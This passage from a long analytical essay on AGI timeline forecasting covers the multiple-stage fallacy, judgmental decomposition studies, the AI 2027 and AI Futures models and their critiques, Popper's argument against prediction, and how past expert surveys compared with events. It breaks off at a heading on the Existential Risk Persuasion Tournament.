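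The lowest probability, 16%, depends heavily on an estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged the hardware of 2023 to be about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected it to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within 15 years. They allowed for large errors, assigning an 80% probability that AGI needs within four orders of magnitude of the brain's computation. But Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15, which Cotra used, is at least five orders of magnitude lower than theirs, enough to close the gap without any improvement in hardware. A reader who prefers Carlsmith's figure might raise the probability of this step from 16% to 80%, which would raise the final result to 2%.

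### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this way of reaching a low probability the multiple-stage fallacy. The main example in *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one, and 0.5 to the power of 6 is 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

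A low probability in 2015 may have been reasonable, but it was a mistake to assume that if Trump won the first four stages, he would still have no better than an even chance at the fifth. A forecaster needs to imagine how much she would learn about the voters from those wins, and Yudkowsky thinks people rarely adjust enough for events they have only imagined.

The same problem can arise with AGI if one hidden fact affects many steps. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be fairly easy or hard, and that each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. Any one step alone has a 60% chance. Multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%, but the correct answer is about 17%, which is half of 0.9 to the power of 10 plus a negligible amount for the hard case. Each success makes the easy case more likely, so the correct probability rises from 60% for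 the first step to 75%, 84% and 88% for the next three.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes in full two further complaints from Yudkowsky. The first is that forecasters often leave out alternative routes. If two independent methods each have a 40% chance of completing a step, the step has a 64% chance of success. The second is that forecasters avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. If ten steps each have a 95% chance of success, there is a 60% chance that all of them succeed, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% will get 11%. Someone who wants a low answer can also get one by adding more steps.

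Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method. The blogger jefftk, whose estimate of cryonics' chances of working Yudkowsky had criticised, thinks this goes too far. He points out that businesses routinely split the path from visitor to customer into stages and predict sales much better than they could by guessing the overall rate. He also thinks that going through the steps protects people from the planning fallacy. His business example is a good defence of the arithmetic, but forecasters of AGI have nothing like a company's records of how many visitors pass each stage.

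### The defence that the estimates are conditional

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated much of this. They admitted that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but defended theirs by saying that its steps were generic enough to cover many possible routes. Their one firm assumption was that AGI by 2043 would run on transistors made in expensive factories.

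They also said that their later probabilities apply to a world already on course for transformative AGI, where companies build chip factories and power stations far faster than today and chips are already very cheap and efficient. Governments in that world are more likely to regulate AI that threatens jobs, and a country that fears losing its economic and military position is more likely to start a war. Engineered pandemics become more dangerous, though natural ones become less so.

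This is a fair answer to the criticism that they treated the steps as independent. It does not show that they adjusted the numbers enough, and readers cannot check, because no one has observed the imagined world. Conditioning raised the estimate in Trump's case, but it does not always do so for early AGI, because higher risks of war and regulation lower the probability. The criticism that they avoided high probabilities matters little for their last five steps, which have a joint probability of 38%, because the result would be only 1.1% even if all five were certain.

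Forecasters can make the opposite mistake when they list many ways for an event to happen. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that slightly wrong estimates can add up in this case too. If five independent routes to AGI each have a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If the true figure for each route were 10%, that chance would be 41%.

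### When splitting a question improves the answer

Psychologists have tested decomposition on quantities they could look up. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper. Some estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated several parts, which the researchers multiplied together. The table shows the factor by which a typical answer was wrong.

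| Quantity | Estimated directly | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the United States in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the United States in a year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of American presidents so far | 1.2 | 1.4 |

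Splitting the question improved estimates of five of six very large numbers, although the improvement was not statistically significant for two of them. Splitting worsened estimates of three of four smaller numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that the method works when the target is extreme and uncertain, and when people can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole. The question about Argentine immigrants did not meet the last condition, because people disagreed about the parts as much as they did about the total.

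Errors in the parts also need to be independent, so that some of them cancel out. If someone overestimates two parts by 20% each, the product is 44% too high. With ten parts, it would be about six times the correct value. MacGregor's chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

These results support Cotra's approach more than they support a chain of ten probabilities. She estimated amounts of computation with more than 30 digits, which nobody can sensibly guess directly. The experiments did not cover the probabilities of events, and it is doubtful whether the steps to AGI are easier to judge than AGI itself. The chance of a depression probably is easier to judge, because economic history offers some guide, but the chance that somebody will invent the right algorithms is about as hard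 to judge as the original question. Decomposition did make people slightly less overconfident. Those who estimated the parts expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, compared with 39% for those who estimated directly, but only about 10% of the answers in each group were that close.

### The model behind AI 2027

A list of the probabilities that each step happens by 2043 does not show when each step happens. If researchers invent the algorithms in 2028, engineers have 15 years to make them cheap, but they have only two if the invention comes in 2041. A forecaster can account for this timing by simulating a date for each step.

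The best-known simulation of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group used an accompanying model to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI as productive as an AI company would be if it had 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast.

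The simpler of the model's two versions started from METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which was then about 15 minutes. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years and a colleague chose a month and a half. The model then calculated when the horizon would reach that length, and moved the date earlier to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

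The forecasters gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon after time t is:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt / T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon. The horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀ / α. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and α is 0.1, this happens after 45 months. The table compares the two curves before accounting for research done by AI.

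| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month and a half of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| A trillion years of work | 53 | 238 months | just under 45 months |

### titotal's critique

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected that such a curve gives an early date almost regardless of the evidence. The blogger, a computational physicist, pointed out that the date of the infinite horizon does not depend on the starting horizon at all. When a Reddit user changed the starting value in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

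The forecasters had given several reasons for the curve. One was that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Another was that a superhuman AGI should have an infinite horizon, but the forecasters were unsure of this because METR scores models on whether they succeed, not whether they outperform people.

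The supposedly exponential version also accelerated, because the model added a speed-up from AI research to every curve. titotal ran the speed-up equation backwards and found it implied that AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

METR's chart then had only 11 data points, which is too few to determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves with three adjustable numbers each, and both matched the data about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, with the superhuman coder arriving anywhere from within a year to never.

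Lifland thanked titotal and paid him $500 for finding mistakes, including a publicity graph that did not represent the model's typical output. But he defended the use of judgement. Forecasters have no data on some influences that could matter a great deal, and he thought it better to estimate them than to leave them out. He also thought forecasters were right to overrule a fitted curve when they had reason to. For example, a curve fitted only to data from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, levelled off at a score of about 0.5, although known solutions score 1.0.

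The RE-Bench example is a good one, because accepting the automatic fit would have been plainly wrong. Leaving out a factor also assumes that it has no effect. But the same freedom to use judgement let the forecasters choose the curve that largely decided the date. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model should have to match past data. More seriously, many models can match so short a record, so the output mainly reflects what the forecasters believe and what follows from it. That is still useful, since other people can change the assumptions. *The practical value of flawed models* had already done so, setting the probability of the superexponential curve to about zero.

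### Revisions through 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the earlier model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when an automated coder that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff will arrive. In 2026 the group restated the test as whether a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. For the period after this milestone, the model simulates how AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and then how quickly fully automated research leads to superintelligence.

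The new model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model with Lifland's middle settings. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller speed-up from AI, one to changed estimates of how time horizons grow, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, and one to the need for computing power to run experiments. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. The forecasters had not noticed this assumption, which ignores diminishing returns.

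With Lifland's settings, the model gave a date of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he set his own median at mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. His range ran from 2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo calculated that replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one would delay his date by five years, to 2034. Also assuming a doubling time of four months would bring it back to 2030.

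METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model's sensitivity to its parameters. The model has 33 of them. One sets whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier or harder, and changing it can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper's alternative model has eight parameters, which makes it easier to understand, but it still requires judgement.

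In April 2026, in response to new data, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. Their grading of AI 2027's predictions also suggested that events were nearly on track. A later 2026 update from the AI Futures Project moved the dates only slightly earlier.

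Extrapolating from Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in March 2026, shows how much these two judgements matter. A three-year horizon, or 6,000 hours of work, is 10.6 doublings away, which would take until January 2031 at 5.5 months per doubling. A one-year horizon is 9.0 doublings away, which would take until March 2029 at 4 months per doubling. Kokotajlo's median is earlier still because growth can accelerate in his model.

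### How much AI speeds up AI research

The dates these models predict also depend on how much AI already speeds up research. When the AI Futures Model came out, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting that AI had begun to speed up their work. The AI Futures Project thought the speedup was probably above zero but could not say how large it was.

METR's investigation at Anthropic produced the most direct estimate so far. If AI use caused about 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration METR found, AI use alone sped up progress about 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.4, ignoring uncertainty about the 80%. Even the low end is well above the AI 2027 model's starting assumption that AI was making research about 10% faster in early 2025. The comparison is loose, because that assumption covered only research on algorithms.

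An outside organisation did this analysis, but Anthropic supplied the measurements, and its customers and investors have reason to welcome evidence of rapid progress. OpenAI also measured for itself how often its agents complete research tasks. Its figures measure something different, because an agent can take over many tasks without making the whole project much faster.

Suppose programming takes 40% of the time in a research project and waiting for experiments takes most of the rest. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4 / 10 = 0.64 of the original time, so it goes 1.6 times as fast. Even instant programming would raise this only to 1.7. The AI Futures Model includes this limit and assumes that once programming is automated, most further gains must come from better research taste or more computing power.

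AI Futures Project staff would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers than extrapolate METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo suggests measuring this speed-up with a good study every six months and extending the trend until every engineer is ten times as productive. Nobody had collected such a series of measurements when he proposed it.

### Why feedback would break a simple extrapolation

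Anyone who extends METR's trend with a constant doubling time assumes that the factors behind the growth will keep balancing out as they have so far. AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time, because each improvement would help produce the next one sooner. But improvements may also become harder to find, which would lengthen it.

The table shows how long the horizon would take to double nine times, from 4 hours to about a working year. The first doubling takes four months in every case.

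| What each doubling does | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|
| Leaves the doubling time unchanged | 36 months |
| Makes research 10% faster | 25 months |
| Makes research 10% faster and the next doubling 10% harder | 36 months |
| Makes the next doubling 10% harder, without speeding up research | 54 months |

The first and third cases produce the same straight line on METR's chart, so the chart cannot show which is correct. They would diverge if AI's contribution to research began growing faster than the difficulty. In the second case, the doubling times shrink as they do on the superexponential curve that titotal criticised, and the horizon would become infinite after 44 months. Real projects would run into limits on computing power and data before then, so the AI Futures Model tracks them separately.

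Faster growth does not prove feedback either. In December 2025 Kokotajlo noticed that METR's trend had steepened since 2024, but he leaned towards attributing this to an unsustainable surge in companies' spending on reinforcement learning. If that is right, growth should return to its earlier rate, whereas with strong feedback it should keep accelerating. He also worried that the cost of longer tasks might lead METR to stop measuring time horizons by 2027. Forecasters could then not use METR's chart to distinguish the two explanations when the difference mattered most.

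## The view that no method can give a date

Extrapolation and component analysis can fail for the same reason. If AGI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, neither a trend fitted to past progress nor a list of components accounts for it. Doubts about extrapolation are therefore not a reason to trust component analysis. The AI researcher Cole Wyeth, a critic of METR's trend, said he did not think anyone had a good inside view either.

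MIRI's 2013 review, by Luke Muehlhauser, gives two more reasons for doubt. Research on expertise suggests that experts judge badly when they get no feedback on their predictions and the situation keeps changing, and both are true of forecasting the first AGI. Outside events could also change the pace of progress, and nobody knows which will happen or in what order. Muehlhauser lists eight, including a collapse of society, public reluctance to build such machines, a breakthrough in brain science and a "Sputnik moment" that starts a race between governments.

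### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some predictions of this kind are logically impossible. He was attacking historicism, his term for the belief that the main aim of social science is to predict the course of history. He reasoned that what people know strongly influences history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will know in the future, so nobody can predict the course of history.

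The argument depends on the claim that anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already know what it was, and so would have made it. For example, engineers published the transformer design in 2017. Anyone who predicted in 2010 exactly how it would work would have had to design it then.

This rules out predicting what an idea will be, but a forecast of AGI's date need not describe the idea. Kurzweil was nearly right about the year a program would beat the world chess champion, although he didn't know how Deep Blue would work. Yudkowsky, who distrusts nearly all dated forecasts, still thinks people can predict that AGI will arrive eventually without knowing its design or who will build it.

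A defender of Popper could make a weaker claim. To estimate when researchers will solve a problem, one needs to know how many ideas are missing and how hard each will be to find, and people usually learn this only by finding them. This is plausible, but unlike a proof it needs evidence, because it is a claim about how badly people judge unsolved problems.

Popper also argued that a trend describes what happened at a particular time and place, and lasts only while the conditions behind it last. He thought historicists were bad at imagining the conditions under which a trend would stop. Someone who extends METR's curve can answer this objection by naming the conditions the trend depends on, such as companies' ability to keep raising their spending, and checking whether they still hold.

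### Hilbert's three problems

Hilbert's remark about three mathematical problems is some evidence for the weaker claim. Mathematicians first solved the problem he expected to take longest, while the Riemann hypothesis, which he expected them to solve first, was still unsolved after they had solved the other two.

Hilbert's exact wording is uncertain. MIRI takes the story from the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham, who wrote only that Hilbert "said something like this". Some versions have 2 to the power √2 instead of √2 to the power √2. The difference does not matter, because the first number is the square of the second, and a number is transcendental (it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients) exactly when its square is. The outcomes are better documented. Rodion Kuzmin settled the √2 problem in 1930, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994.

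One anecdote is weak evidence, especially one that people repeat because the forecast went wrong. A random ordering of three problems has a one in six chance of being exactly backwards. Still, Hilbert knew mathematics far better than anyone knows general intelligence, and he was wrong about which problem was hardest. This is a problem for forecasts based on missing abilities, because their dates depend on the hardest of those abilities.

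Forecasters can more easily estimate how long problems of a certain kind usually stay open. Davidson's comparison with notable conjectures suggested a first-trial probability of about 1/170 a year. If we apply his formula to Hilbert's three problems in 1920, counting the years each had already been open, the chances of a solution within a century are about 18% for Fermat's last theorem, 30% for the Riemann hypothesis and 35% for the √2 problem. Together, these chances imply roughly one solution, and there were two. The test is not entirely fair, because Davidson chose his figure with knowledge of later proofs, but it shows that a forecaster can give sensible odds for a group of problems without knowing which will be solved first.

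### Aircraft and nuclear weapons

Yudkowsky makes a similar claim about inventions in his dialogue against Cotra's report. He says people foresaw aircraft and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. Two years beforehand, some still said these inventions were fifty years away, and others had announced decades too early that success was near.

The history of aircraft fits this view well. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in December 1903. Sixty years earlier, British engineers had promoted an airline that would use steam-powered aeroplanes.

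The atomic bomb is a weaker example. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel and set their use in the 1950s. But by 1943 the United States was building factories to make the material, and the people running the project did not expect to wait fifty years. In 1941 a British government committee estimated that material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The first test took place in July 1945, about a year and a half later.

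The committee came this close by analysing components. Its members understood the physics and could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed and work out how to separate it. Nobody has a comparable description of AGI. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers at the leading edge may know something that helps them predict the timing, but he advises everyone else to plan for no more than two years' warning.

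### Degrees of agnosticism

People who say the date is unknown can have very different timescales in mind. In a 2009 conversation that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years was more reasonable. Muehlhauser responded to disagreements of this size with his rule that nobody should be 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, or that it is more than 100 years away.

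Somebody who was certain in 2013 that AGI would arrive in 2080 would have satisfied the rule. Yet Davidson's central estimate breaks it, even though he designed his method for a forecaster who knows almost nothing about AI. He gave only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, and even if that rose a little by 2120, it would leave more than 70% for waits of over a century. The rule and Davidson's method are both careful attempts to express ignorance, but they contradict each other.

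Wyeth goes further than Muehlhauser. He describes himself as "radically" uncertain and says that his uncertainty is roughly in the exponent, meaning that he does not know even the order of magnitude of the wait. One way to model this is to treat a wait of 1 to 10 years as exactly as likely as one of 10 to 100 years, and so on up to some maximum, M:

chance that the wait is shorter than t years = log₁₀(t) / log₁₀(M)

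Wyeth did not propose these numbers, but they show what such a view implies.

| Longest wait considered | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 30 years | More than 100 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 33% | 49% | 33% | 32 years |
| 10,000 years | 25% | 37% | 50% | 100 years |
| 100,000 years | 20% | 30% | 60% | 316 years |
| 10 million years | 14% | 21% | 71% | 3,162 years |

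Only the last row breaks Muehlhauser's rule. The median is very little use because it depends almost entirely on the maximum, which is an arbitrary choice. The chance of AGI within ten years depends much less on the maximum.

Uncertainty does not necessarily make the expected date later, either. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue insists that anyone who might be wrong should widen their forecast and so move its median later. Yudkowsky replies that a forecast with a median of 50,000 years would be wider still, but would imply about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which hardly anyone would call modest.

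### Acting without a date

The main reply to agnostics is that anyone who has to act already relies on some estimate of how likely AGI is by various dates. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrived within ten years, and would otherwise be wasted. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI in that time is above 5%. An official who rejects the spending because nobody can predict AGI is acting as if the chance were below 5%.

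Yudkowsky declines to name a median year because he thinks naming years makes people reason worse, but he conceded in 2021 that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050.

However, the official can decide without a full distribution. They need to know only whether the chance is above or below 5%, and every row of the table above puts it higher. A forecaster who uses Davidson's central first-trial probability and counts 70 years of failure gets 2.6% and would keep the money. The official and the forecaster would then have to settle which way of representing ignorance is more reasonable, but they would not have to agree on a date.

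Beliefs are also hard to infer from behaviour. Wyeth suggested that interest rates would be very high if AGI were due in 2030, presumably because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. One of his critics answered that the institutions whose trades set prices mostly do not think about AGI. If so, low rates are weak evidence that AGI is far away.

Better models might not produce a useful central date. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report that Wyeth co-wrote, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential, the mean or median forecast may tell decision-makers little. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold, for combined growth of about 11-fold a year. Other research they cite gives a figure of 6-fold for algorithms, which would raise the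 total to about 22-fold. After ten years, the two estimates differ by a factor of 1,024 (ten doublings).

The dates implied by the same figures differ much less. Effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold in 9.5 years at the lower rate and 7.4 years at the higher one. Uncertainty about growth therefore makes a forecast of what AI will be like in 2036 less reliable than a forecast of when it will cross a known threshold. For AGI, however, the threshold is also unknown. Genewein and colleagues recommend using several models, tracking measurable indicators and revising the forecasts often.

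### Forecasts as scenarios

RAND's answer is to plan for several possible futures. Sarma and colleagues concede that researchers may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence about AGI, in which case more data might not settle their disputes. They still rate trends in computing power, trends in investment and the general shift towards earlier forecasts as robust signals, meaning consistent and independent but not necessarily accurate. They rate specific dates as weak signals.

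They compare early AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. They also want forecasters to estimate how different policies would change the outlook, because a government cannot learn from a probability alone what its choices would achieve. Their advice on when to act varies by policy area.

| Policy area | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a system demonstrates a dangerous ability, even before its release |
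| Research, skilled staff and infrastructure | Continuously, whatever date seems likely |
| Jobs and retraining | When economic effects appear, with funds and benefit systems prepared beforehand |

Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider long timelines. Their examples include AI automating software projects that last several weeks and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

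Such triggers need exact definitions. If METR's trend continues from Claude Mythos Preview, and a two-week project is taken to mean 80 hours of work, AI would reach a 50% success rate on such projects between late 2026 and July 2027, and an 80% success rate between April 2027 and August 2028, depending on the doubling time. A government that did not specify the success rate could face about six months of dispute over whether the trigger had been met if horizons double quickly, and more than a year if they double slowly.

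The RAND report itself warns against automatic trip wires. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The report favours using indicators to guide regular reviews instead. This is sensible when nobody can foresee the circumstances, but officials can ignore an indicator that doesn't commit them to any action as easily as a forecast.

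Preparing for early AGI also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions this prevents. They therefore prioritise measures that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems. If the shortest forecasts are right, even these measures may not be ready in time.

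An agnostic can support such measures and reject confident forecasts that AGI will come soon or late. She cannot conclude that AGI is far away, since even Deutsch, who saw no progress towards it, thought the missing idea might come at any time. Yudkowsky points out that her own ignorance does not show that everyone else is ignorant. However, he would expect anyone whose model is good enough to date AGI to also make bold predictions about nearer events, which she can check.

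## How the forecasts have compared with events

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes, and most of the dates are still in the future. Even after a date passes, the outcome may reveal very little about how good the forecast was. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) reports that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI researchers when machines would do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median reply gave a 10% chance by 2024. If no such machine existed by then, that hardly distinguishes this forecast from one that gave a 1% chance, because the first had put the chance of no such machine at 90% and the second at 99%.

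Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses. Most of the evidence therefore concerns nearer events, such as benchmark scores. A forecaster who predicts those correctly could still be wrong about AGI.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined published AGI dates. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a forecaster had dated only partial AI or superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged. He also had to interpret phrases such as "during this century".

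The predictions commonly differed by fifty years, and about a third put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The data did not support the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy Armstrong and Sotala could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

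Fifteen predictions of when AI would arrive had already failed by 2012. They had put AI about as many years away as the other predictions did, which led Armstrong and Sotala to suspect that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because only predictions with waiting times short enough to end by 2012 could have failed. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2060 could not yet have failed, however bad the reasoning behind it.

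The study became known for an incorrect finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than whether an expert had made it. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks therefore each appeared as both expert and non-expert. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

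Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation.

| Group | AI expected in 10 to 25 years | AI expected in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All forecasters | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. They may differ because AGI researchers know more than others, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The table cannot show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates have not yet passed.

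The collection is also a poor sample of what researchers believed. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a later version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who think AI is near also have more reason to publish a date.

### Michie's poll of 1972

A poll can reach people who would never have published a forecast. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the answers were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

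The median forecast in Michie's poll was 50 years, or 2022 (Grace, 2015, *Michie and overoptimism*). Respondents seem to have had only five options, so some who chose 50 years might otherwise have said 35. Even so, they expected a longer wait than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys up to 2015. This is evidence against the common story that early AI researchers always thought success was twenty years away. The poll has 63 usable answers to this question, and the collection of published predictions contains only eleven others from before 1980.

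If no system available in 2022 was an AGI, at least half of Michie's respondents gave dates that were too early, though nobody can yet say by how much. Michie wrote that the field had no objective basis for such forecasts and that he could only record opinions.

Muehlhauser noticed in 2015 that the median forecast had been moving later by about a year every year, so the expected wait for AI stayed about the same. That pattern has since ended. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

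### Hanson's subfields in 2026

The table shows some of the answers to Hanson's survey about the distance to human-level ability, extended to 2026 at a constant pace.

| Subfield and researcher | Distance covered in the previous 20 years | Distance covered by 2026 at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning, Melanie Mitchell (2012) | 5% | 8.5% |
| Natural language processing, Claire Cardie (2013) | 20% | 33% |
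| Language, Henry Kautz (2016) | 10% | 15% |
| Robotic grasping, Aaron Dollar (2014) | Under 1% | Under 2% |

The figures for language are far too low. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing in 2025. That score is hard to reconcile with having covered a third of the distance or less, though it doesn't prove that language is a solved problem. In 2014 Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, told Hanson that speech recognition and translation had become usable but that deeper question answering still had far to go. Language models now answer difficult questions in most academic subjects.

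AI has probably also improved at analogy much faster than Mitchell's figure implied. In the first ARC-AGI test, a system has to work out a rule from a few pairs of pictures and apply it to a new one, which is a form of analogical reasoning. Claude Opus 5 has solved nearly all of these puzzles. However, they test only one kind of analogy, and developers had years to work on them.

Progress in grasping is much harder to judge because Hendrycks and colleagues left physical skills out of their tests, and scores for language and puzzles do not measure how well a robot handles objects. In 2023, robots still could not assemble any given Lego set or fold laundry as well as the best people, although researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected them to reach that level at laundry by about 2021. Dollar's low estimate may therefore have been a reasonable sign that grasping would take longer than language.

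Some of the researchers had noticed the change of pace. Kautz reported a clear acceleration over the previous five years, and in 2015 the data analyst David Kelley saw one over the previous two or three. Dividing 20 years of progress by 20 gives an average rate that hides any such acceleration. Mitchell, Cardie and other researchers of their generation could therefore have described the past accurately and still given Hanson numbers that were useless for predicting the next decade.

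### Two surveys with the same milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened by 2023. By his count, they had dated six milestones too early and six too late. They gave the correct year, 2023, for AI writing a high-school history essay. Events fell outside their 90% range only once. They had been 90% sure that a program would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and none had.

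The grading involved judgement, because it is rarely obvious when a program first does something as well as a person. Early and late errors also seem to have stopped balancing out after 2023. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of the best journals in 2066. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. If mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in 2026, the journal milestone will have come about 40 years early.

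Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same questions and mostly new respondents. By the following year, AI had reached nine of the milestones that Alexander checked, all sooner than the median forecast. The respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT then reached five more milestones within about three months, although the median forecasts had put them four to ten years away.

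Researchers were also bad at judging which tasks were easier. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones correlated only weakly with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2). This is a problem for forecasts that estimate when AGI will arrive by ranking the abilities AI still lacks.

Alexander suggests that many respondents give a waiting time that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Someone who always says "six years" for a moderately hard task will name 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI first manages the task in 2023, the 2016 answer looks impressive and the 2022 answer looks foolish. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date for a milestone moved three years later, about half the shift that this habit alone would produce. The 2016 survey's success was therefore probably partly luck, and one good result is weak evidence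 that a method works.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

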